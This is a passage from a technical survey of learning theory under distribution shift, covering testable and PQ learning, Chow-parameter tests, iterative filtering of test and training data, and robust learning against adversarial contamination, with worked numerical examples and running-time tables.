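|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Log-concave, variance 1 in every direction | Arbitrary, error O(λ) + ε | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General halfspaces | Gaussian | Realizable | Time d^(log(1/ε)) |
| General halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Arbitrary, error O(λ) + ε | Time d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | Arbitrary, error O(λ) + ε | Time d^(log(s/ε)) |
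| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | Realizable | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | Realizable | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |

The last two rows are lower bounds for error 0.1 and large d, and they hold even though ordinary learning needs only about 2^√d steps. The finite list of Gaussian points from the last section shows why the bound for convex sets is so high. Suppose the test distribution draws from a long list of such points, and the true convex set is the convex hull of a random half of them. A test sample without repeats looks Gaussian, so the learner must accept. But a fresh Gaussian point almost never lands in this hull, so every training label is −1, and the learner can't tell which half of the list should be +1.

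*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) showed that the running time for general halfspaces is close to the best possible for statistical query algorithms, at least when ε is below about 1/d⁴. Suppose all the training labels are +1, and the test data are Gaussian except in one hidden direction, where a small cluster lies far out but the low-degree moments still match those of a Gaussian. A halfspace could cut off that cluster, so the learner must reject. Because it must also accept a true Gaussian, it would have to detect the hidden direction, and no fast statistical query algorithm can do that. This difficulty disappears for a single halfspace if each label makes up at least an ε share of the training data, but it remains for intersections of two general halfspaces.

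The same paper gives faster algorithms for intersections of k homogeneous halfspaces under this balance condition. The learner uses the training data to find a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the direction perpendicular to each of the k boundaries. It lays a fine grid of directions over the subspace, forms every intersection of k halfspaces from the grid, and keeps those with low training error as candidates. It then measures how often each pair of candidates disagrees on the test inputs. One candidate is close to the true intersection, so if no pair disagrees often, all the candidates are accurate. The running time is polynomial in d for fixed k and ε, whereas the exponent of d in the earlier method grew with k/ε.

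### Why the training marginal matters

All these algorithms assume a well-behaved training marginal. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such an assumption, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs of variables), a long-standing open problem, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely. The problem is this hard even if the data keep a margin from the boundary, but it becomes feasible if the learner can request the labels of points of its choice before it sees the test set.

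A learner can sometimes check the training marginal too. According to the 2023 paper, a universal tester-learner could replace the training step for homogeneous halfspaces. The combined algorithm would accept if the training marginal is strongly log-concave and the test marginal is log-concave.

### Testing one trained classifier

The classical discrepancy compares all pairs of classifiers in the class. In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead fixed the trained classifier h and compared it with each f in the class. The resulting localized discrepancy is the largest value of

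P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(h ≠ f).

If it is at most ε, the test error of h is at most its training error plus λ + ε, by the same triangle inequality as in the classical bound.

To certify this, the tester computes the Chow parameters of h on the test inputs, using h's predictions as the labels. These parameters are the averages of h(x) multiplied by each low-degree monomial. The tester rejects if they differ from their values under the training marginal. It also compares the ordinary moments.

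L1 sandwiching is now enough, because nothing in the argument needs to be squared. Since h and f are both ±1, the probability that they disagree is (1 − average of h·f)/2, and replacing f with its upper polynomial p_up changes h·f by at most p_up − p_down at any point. The average of h·p_up is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average of p_up − p_down is a weighted sum of moments, so both carry over to the test data.

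For arbitrary labels, the error bound falls from 32λ + ε to λ + opt + ε. With λ = 2% and opt = 1%, it falls from 64% + ε to 3% + ε. The change also helps with classes whose known L2 sandwiching polynomials have a very high degree. For Boolean circuits of fixed depth, the exponent of d now grows with a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. The earlier method covered only formulas and needed an exponent of at least the square root of the formula's size.

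The Chow test works for any classifier h and needs only the classifier's outputs. A vendor could therefore train a model and publish its training error and Chow parameters, and a hospital could run the test on its own unlabeled scans. The hospital would still have to trust the vendor's figures and the assumption about the training marginal. It also couldn't observe λ, so the model could still be wrong on scans that pass the test.

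Like the moment test, the Chow test is impractical when ε is small. For intersections of k halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a test that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. They prove that if the training labels are balanced and h nearly agrees with the true intersection under a Gaussian, the two can differ only close to the boundary of h or far from the origin. The test therefore counts the test points near the boundary and checks that few lie far from the origin. The proven limit on where the two differ holds at every point in space, so no test distribution can make the test wrongly accept h.

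The test is also universal, which means it accepts many harmless shifts. It must accept any test distribution whose fourth moment and density are bounded by fixed constants in every direction. Such a distribution can have several clusters or heavier tails than a Gaussian. The guarantee doesn't cover data that include a yes/no measurement, because such a measurement has no bounded density.

These advantages require training time exponential in k⁵/ε, which, leaving out constants, is e^320 for two halfspaces and ε = 0.1. The guarantee also allows almost no label noise, since λ must be below about e^(−k/ε), or 2×10^(−9) in this example. The Chow test handles much more noise but has weaker completeness. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it may reject even when the two marginals are very close.

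The evidence for all these guarantees comes from proofs and not from trials on real data.

### Neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended TDS learning from classification to predicting real numbers with small neural networks. The error is now the square root of the average squared error, and the bound is again opt + λ + ε. The results cover networks of any fixed depth whose activation functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their output can't change faster than in proportion to their input. They require one of two conditions on the training inputs:

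- The inputs are bounded and hypercontractive, so the functions that the method uses rarely take values far above their typical size.
- In every direction, the probability of a value above t falls faster than exponentially in t, as it does for a Gaussian.

The labels must also have a bounded moment of some degree above 2, such as the average of y⁴, under both the training and the test distribution. Nobody can check this for the missing test labels, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary. Otherwise, rare test points with very large labels could dominate the squared error without appearing in the sample.

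For bounded inputs, the algorithm picks reference points from both data sets and uses a kernel to compute every input's similarity to each of them. It then looks for a weighted sum of these similarities whose average square is noticeably larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and rejects if it finds one. The difference between the learner's prediction and that of the best network is approximately a weighted sum of these similarities, so if the algorithm accepts, this difference stays small on the test data. Unlike in polynomial regression, the kernel saves time here.

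For networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid (smooth S-shaped) activations, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the bound on the labels, if the inputs are bounded and the network's other parameters are constants. For a single ReLU, which outputs the larger of w·x and zero, the running time has an extra factor of 2^(1/ε), ignoring constants. The algorithm outputs a kernel function that competes with the best network. It doesn't certify an already trained network.

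### Shift multiaccuracy

Like the classical bound, λ + opt equals 3·opt when there is no distribution shift, which is a 30% error rate if the best classifier errs on 10% of examples. The factor of 3 also meant that the hardness of reaching opt + ε implied nothing about TDS learning, since fast algorithms reach 1.01·opt for halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter benchmark, called shift multiaccuracy after a related idea in algorithmic fairness. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is the largest value, over all f in the class, of

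P_test(h(x) ≠ f(x)) − P_train(y ≠ f(x)).

If it is at most ε, h disagrees with each f on the test inputs at most ε more often than the training labels do. The formula uses no test labels. If f* is the classifier that achieves λ, then h disagrees with f* on test inputs at a rate of at most the training error of f* plus ε. Adding the test error of f*, as in the classical bound, gives h a test error of at most λ + ε.

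A classifier with low training error can still do badly by this measure. Suppose the training labels are fair coin flips and h is a halfspace. The reversed halfspace disagrees with h everywhere but errs on only half of the training labels, so the shift multiaccuracy error is 50%. If h instead flips a coin for each input, it disagrees with every halfspace half the time, and the shift multiaccuracy error is 0. The learner may therefore need to output a randomized classifier. It finds one by repeatedly calling an ordinary agnostic learner on the training data and then runs the Chow test.

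Without shift, the new bound is 2·opt + ε, or about 20% in the example above. Stavropoulos also proves that, for a given h, the shift multiaccuracy error is exactly the largest amount by which the test error can exceed λ, over all possible test labels. A better bound would therefore need a different h or some knowledge of the test labels.

Casacuberta and colleagues showed in 2026 that a learner that meets the new benchmark can also be converted into an ordinary agnostic learner, but an excess error of ε becomes about √ε. The known lower bound of d^(1/ε²) for agnostic learning of halfspaces therefore implies a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning in the statistical query model. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²) time. For ε = 0.1, the exponents are on the order of 10 and 100, and the true exponent could be anywhere between them.

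### How many examples are needed?

The new definition also makes it possible to characterize the sample size, using a form of distribution testing that ignores differences the concept class can't detect. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) calls this identity testing against a class. The tester must accept if the unknown distribution equals a reference distribution, and reject if the class contains a classifier whose average differs by more than ε between the two.

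In one example, the data are yes/no features of patients with a disease, and the same features are uniformly distributed in the general population. The tester checks whether the patients' features are also uniform or whether a small decision tree describes a subgroup that is overrepresented among them. For halfspaces, about d/ε² examples are enough, far fewer than for testing whether the two distributions are fully equal.

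The sample size depends on Rademacher complexity, which also governs testable learning. Bun and colleagues' tester estimates the complexity on the sample and rejects if it is too high. Otherwise, the sample averages are accurate for every classifier in the class at once, and the tester can compare them with the reference values.

Stavropoulos shows that an identity tester and an agnostic learner can be combined into a TDS learner. TDS learning must compare averages of h·f, but the identity tester compares only averages of f. The TDS learner therefore runs the tester a second time on an altered sample, which keeps about half of the test inputs that h labels +1 and replaces all the others with training inputs.

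If the Rademacher complexity at sample size m is at most ε, TDS learning is possible with m times a polynomial in 1/ε examples. If the complexity is at least a certain constant times ε, any TDS learner needs on the order of √m examples, even when the training labels contain no errors.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, Stavropoulos developed the definition of shift multiaccuracy and the learning framework. AI tools helped search the literature, write the paper and check proofs. They also helped find the connection to identity testing and the exact formula for the worst-case test error.

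## Can a learner discard only the bad data points?

A TDS learner accepts or rejects the whole test set, so a few odd points can leave the user with no predictions. Moment tests make this likely. Suppose a hospital's 10,000 test inputs follow the same standard Gaussian distribution as the training inputs, except that a faulty scanner has set x₁ to 30 in one of them. The average of x₁⁴ should be about 3, but that one point adds 30⁴/10,000 = 81, so the test rejects the whole set, even though one point can change the error on it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

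### Abstaining on individual points

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, had already defined a finer model, PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution. The learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, as in TDS learning. It outputs a classifier and a selector, which decides for each input whether to predict or abstain. In the realizable case, it must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

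- Accuracy: at most an ε share of test points receive a wrong prediction.
- Rejection rate: the selector abstains on at most a ρ share of fresh points from the training distribution.

The second condition limits abstention only on training-like points, because the selector should abstain on every test point if the test inputs look nothing like the training inputs. Still, the abstention rate on test points is at most ρ plus the total variation distance between the training and test marginals. If ρ is 1% and that distance is 3%, the selector abstains on at most 4% of the test points.

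The first condition counts errors as a share of all test points, including those the selector abstains on. If ε is 1% and the selector accepts only 2% of the test points, half of the predictions could be wrong.

The learner needs to see the test inputs before it chooses the selector. Otherwise an adversary could find one accepted input that the classifier gets wrong and fill the test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with the trained one on the training data but often disagrees with it on the test data. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search. In a small experiment, they trained a variant of the algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower and upper case. It kept high accuracy and abstained mostly on capitals.

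They also warn that a learner can abstain more often on groups that are rare in the training data, such as dark-skinned people in some face datasets. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

Each search for a second classifier is an agnostic learning problem, which is intractable for arbitrary marginals. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, which is somewhat easier than agnostic learning. A reliable learner must make almost no false positives, and miss few more positives than the best classifier in the class that makes no false positives. But even learning conjunctions efficiently in the PQ model would solve the open problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently, so fast PQ learning, like fast TDS learning, needs assumptions about the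 training marginal.

Their algorithm also introduced the useful trick of splitting the points by predicted label before comparing test with training. Suppose the training inputs are u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. No halfspace through the origin separates ±u from ±v, because every such halfspace puts opposite points on opposite sides. After the split, one group contains, say, only u and v, which a halfspace can separate.

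### Filtering the test data

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first PQ learners for halfspaces and several other classes whose running time is polynomial in d for fixed ε. They assume a known, well-behaved training marginal, such as a Gaussian. After discarding a few extreme points, their filter works as follows:

1. Among all polynomials of degree k whose average square is at most 1 under the training marginal, find the one with the largest average square on the remaining test points.
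2. If this average is below a limit R, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cut-off such that the squared polynomial exceeds it at least R times as often on the test points as under the training marginal. Remove the test points above the cut-off and return to step 1.

If we ignore constants and sampling error, a suitable cut-off always exists. The average of a nonnegative quantity is the area under the curve showing the probability that the quantity exceeds each cut-off. If the test curve were never more than R times as high as the training curve, the average square would be at most R, and the filter would have stopped.

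In the scanner example, the square of the polynomial x₁²/√3 averages 1 under a Gaussian but about 28 on the test set. With R = 20, the filter can remove every point where x₁ is above 6 or below −6. A Gaussian produces such a value about twice in a billion draws, so this removes the faulty scan and almost nothing else.

The same ratio limits how much of the training distribution the filter removes over the whole run. Each removed region's share of the test data is at least R times its share of the training distribution. Together, the removed regions hold at most all of the test data, so they hold at most 1/R of the training distribution, or 5% for R = 20. If the shift is small, the filter removes much less. The removed share of the test data exceeds the removed share of the training distribution by at most the total variation distance, so the removed share of the training distribution is at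 most that distance divided by R − 1. For a distance of 2% and R = 20, this is about 0.1%.

When the filter stops, every squared polynomial of degree k has an average on the kept points of at most about R times its training average. This is weaker than matching moments but enough for the proof behind TDS learning, which only needs upper limits on the averages of two squared polynomials. The weaker guarantee introduces a factor of R, or about 1/ρ, so the final error is at most a constant times λ/ρ, plus ε.

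For halfspaces with arbitrary labels and Gaussian inputs, the algorithm takes about d^(1/ε⁴) steps. For homogeneous halfspaces in the realizable case, the learner doesn't need a filter. It can abstain in the thin wedges between the plausible boundaries, which takes polynomial time and requires no test data.

### Tolerating small shifts

A PQ learner can also decide whether to accept a whole test set. It counts the test points on which the selector abstains and rejects the set if there are too many. This makes it a tolerant TDS learner, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test marginals is at most a chosen θ. Goel and colleagues analyze the filter directly and obtain a test error of O(λ) + 2θ + ε, without the factor of 1/ρ. Their algorithm also accepts any test distribution that gives each region at most twice its training probability. This allows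 some large shifts, such as restricting the training distribution to a region that holds half its probability.

The same method fixes the oversensitive moment test in testable learning. The algorithm filters the labeled sample, rejects the sample if the filter removes too many points, and otherwise runs regression on the remaining points.

These results need L2 sandwiching polynomials with bounded coefficients. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) removes the bound on the coefficients and weakens the requirement to L1 sandwiching for tolerant testable learning. Its tester-learner accepts any marginal within distance τ of the assumed one and guarantees error opt + τ + ε. It works for any fixed log-concave distribution, where no earlier tester-learner reached error opt + ε even for a single halfspace.

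### Iterative Chow Filtering

In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that L1 sandwiching is also enough for PQ learning. It had worked for TDS learning because the tester compared Chow parameters, the simplest of which is the classifier's average output, but a PQ learner can't require these parameters to match.

Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the classifier h outputs 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of h is 1/2 in training and 1 on the test data. The selector would have to change the accepted data drastically to make these averages match, but it can't abstain on much of [0, 1] because that interval contains half of the training distribution. The test data are also harmless because they give each part of [0, 1] only twice its training probability, so if h errs on 1% of training inputs, it errs on at most 2%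 of test inputs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore ask only for one-sided domination. For nonnegative low-degree polynomials p, the averages of h·p and (1 − h)·p over the accepted test points should each be at most about R times the corresponding training average. In the example, this holds with R = 2.

To see why this is enough, let f be the best classifier in the class, also with outputs 0 and 1. The share of points where h outputs 1 and f outputs 0 is the average of h·(1 − f). If p_down is the lower sandwiching polynomial for f, then 1 − p_down is a nonnegative polynomial that is never below 1 − f. Domination limits the average of h·(1 − p_down) on the accepted test points to R times its training average, and that training average is close to the training average of h·(1 − f). The same argument with the upper polynomial covers the points where h outputs 0 and f outputs 1. So h and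 f disagree on accepted test points at most about R times as often as on training points.

The filter enforces domination by searching for a violation, which is a polynomial p for which h·|p| has a small average in training but h·p has a large average on the remaining test points. It then removes the points where h·|p| is largest and repeats the search. It treats 1 − h in the same way, so it again splits the points by predicted label, now in combination with polynomials.

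Setting R = 1/ρ gives a rejection rate of at most ρ, and the share of test points that are accepted and misclassified is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/ρ + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the classifier that achieves λ. If all three error rates are 0.1% and ρ is 5%, the bound is 4.1% + ε. If they are 1%, it is 41% + ε, so the guarantee is useful only when the labels are very clean. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that when the best classifier errs on a share λ of the data, any PQ learner may have an error or rejection rate on the order of √λ, or 10% for λ = 1%.

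The change from L2 to L1 matters most for classes such as DNF formulas. A DNF formula, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and not vaccinated)", has size s equal to its number of terms, the parts joined by "or". For uniform bits and constant error and rejection rates, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s). With a million terms, √s is 1,000 and log² s is about 400 (using base 2), ignoring constants and the extra logarithmic factors in the old bound. Neither running time is practical, but the new exponent grows far more slowly and is close to that of learning without distribution shift.

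### Corrupted training data

Filters can also clean training data. In bounded contamination, the learner's data starts as a clean sample whose labels some classifier f in the class fits perfectly. An adversary sees this sample and replaces up to a fraction η of the examples. The learner must do well on the clean distribution.

Polynomial regression tolerates flipped labels, but one corrupted input can raise a good polynomial's error without limit. Suppose the polynomial that best approximates f contains the term 0.1·x₁³, and the adversary sets x₁ to 1,000 in one of 10,000 examples. The term then equals 100 million at that point, which adds about 10,000 to the polynomial's average error. The constant polynomial 0 has an average error of 1, so regression will not return the good polynomial.

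For this reason, researchers long believed that low-degree approximation protected only against label noise, but Klivans and colleagues proved in 2025 that it also protects against corrupted inputs. Since f is always +1 or −1, a polynomial p* that approximates it closely has a square near 1 on most clean data, so the polynomial (p*)² − 1 has a small average absolute value there. The learner doesn't know p*, so it filters the data until every low-degree polynomial with a small average absolute value on clean inputs also has a small average on the remaining data. The average of (p*)² on the remaining data is then about 1 or less, so the corrupted points that remain can do little more harm than flipped labels. The learner then runs regression on the filtered data.

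The error is at most 2η + ε. Suppose the adversary replaces 5% of the examples, so η = 0.05, and the filter removes corrupted points making up 3% of the sample but misses the other 2%. The missed points can cause errors on about 2% of the clean sample. The filter removes at most about as many clean points as corrupted ones, so the classifier may err on another 3% that it was not trained on. It may also err on the 5% that the adversary deleted. The total is 10%, or 2η, however the corrupted points are split between removed and missed.

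The method works for every class with low-degree approximating polynomials and doesn't require sandwiching polynomials. It gave the first nontrivial algorithms for learning convex sets and monotone functions under bounded contamination.

### When most of the data are adversarial

The same paper allows heavy contamination, in which the adversary can't remove clean examples but may add many more. If the final data set is Q times as large as the clean sample, the learner's error is at most Q·opt_total + ε, where opt_total is the lowest error of any classifier in the class on the whole data set. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are clean, and the best halfspace makes 50 mistakes on all 10,000. Then Q is 10, opt_total is 0.5% and the bound is 5% + ε, even though 90% of the data are adversarial. But if the adversary labels its 9,000 points with coin flips, opt_total rises to nearly 45% and the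 bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q·opt_total, because it can't identify which examples are clean and its error bound may have to include all of the best classifier's mistakes.

The algorithm needs L1 sandwiching polynomials, and monotone functions show why ordinary approximation isn't enough. Suppose the clean labels are either all +1 or all −1. The adversary adds an equal number of uniformly random inputs with the opposite label, so the learner can't tell which half is clean and can do no better than guess. A monotone function constrains the labels of two inputs only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate, which happens with probability below 10^(−12) for two random 100-bit strings. Some monotone function therefore almost certainly fits the whole data set, so opt_total is 0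 and the guarantee requires an error of at most ε. Any learner needs 2^(cd) examples to achieve this, for some constant c > 0, whereas 2^Õ(√d) steps are enough under bounded contamination.

### From 2η to η

For bounded contamination, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002 that a learner can't generally achieve an error below 2η if it must output a deterministic classifier. Suppose one input makes up 10% of the data, and two classifiers differ only in how they label it. With η = 5%, the adversary can flip half of that input's labels, and the sample looks the same whichever classifier is correct. A deterministic learner must choose one label, and if it chooses wrongly, its error is 10%. A learner that flips a coin for this input has an error of 5% either way.

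In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) showed that randomized classifiers can achieve error η + ε in general if the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs. For each candidate c in the class, the learner estimates how much of the sample the adversary must have corrupted if c is the true classifier. It then looks for a randomized classifier whose error against each candidate is at most that candidate's estimate plus ε. The true classifier's estimate is at most about η, so the error against it is at most about η + ε. In the example, each of the two candidates requires 5% corruption, and the coin flip's error is at most 5% against both.

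Randomization matters only for inputs that appear often. If no single input has much probability, as with Gaussian data, one can flip the coin for each input in advance and keep the result. This gives a deterministic classifier with about the same error.

Blanc proved that a suitable randomized classifier exists but gave no efficient way to find it, even with an oracle that returns the best classifier in the class for any labeled data set. In September 2026, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, solved this problem with a repeated game:

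1. Start with a weighted mixture of candidates.
2. Take their weighted majority vote as the classifier for this round.
3. Shift weight toward candidates against which the vote's error most exceeds the estimated corruption, and return to step 2.

After many rounds, the learner outputs one of the votes at random. A lemma of Blanc shows that the vote's error exceeds the estimated corruption by at most ε, on average over the current mixture. Standard results on online optimization extend this bound to each fixed candidate, on average over the rounds. The bound therefore holds for the true classifier, although the learner never identifies it.

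With the oracle, the game takes polynomial time, but implementing the oracle is NP-hard even for halfspaces. A second version replaces the candidates with low-degree polynomials and filters the data in every round. It needs no oracle and improves on the 2025 algorithm's running times. The table gives the exponent of d, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Concept class | Clean inputs | Error 2η + ε (2025) | Error η + ε (2026) |
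|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | log k/ε⁸ | log k/ε² |
| Signs of degree-q polynomials | Gaussian | q²/ε⁸ | q²/ε² |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | √d/ε⁸ | √d/ε² |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | √d/ε⁸ | √d/ε |

With 5% contamination, the guaranteed upper bound on error falls from about 10% to about 5%. For a single halfspace with Gaussian inputs, the new algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, the same number as agnostic learning requires.

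According to the paper's AI disclosure, the main ideas came from people, and an early version that required sandwiching polynomials used no AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then helped complete the proof that ordinary approximating polynomials are enough.

The efficient algorithm still assumes that the clean inputs follow a hypercontractive distribution, such as a Gaussian, any log-concave distribution or independent bits. The learner also needs a separate reference sample of unlabeled inputs that the adversary hasn't touched. For a hospital, this means a batch of scans, with or without diagnoses, that it knows to be genuine and representative. Reaching η requires some information about the clean inputs, because Blanc proved that a learner that must work for every input distribution and sees only the contaminated sample can't generally do better than 1.5η, or 7.5% in this example, however much data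 it has.
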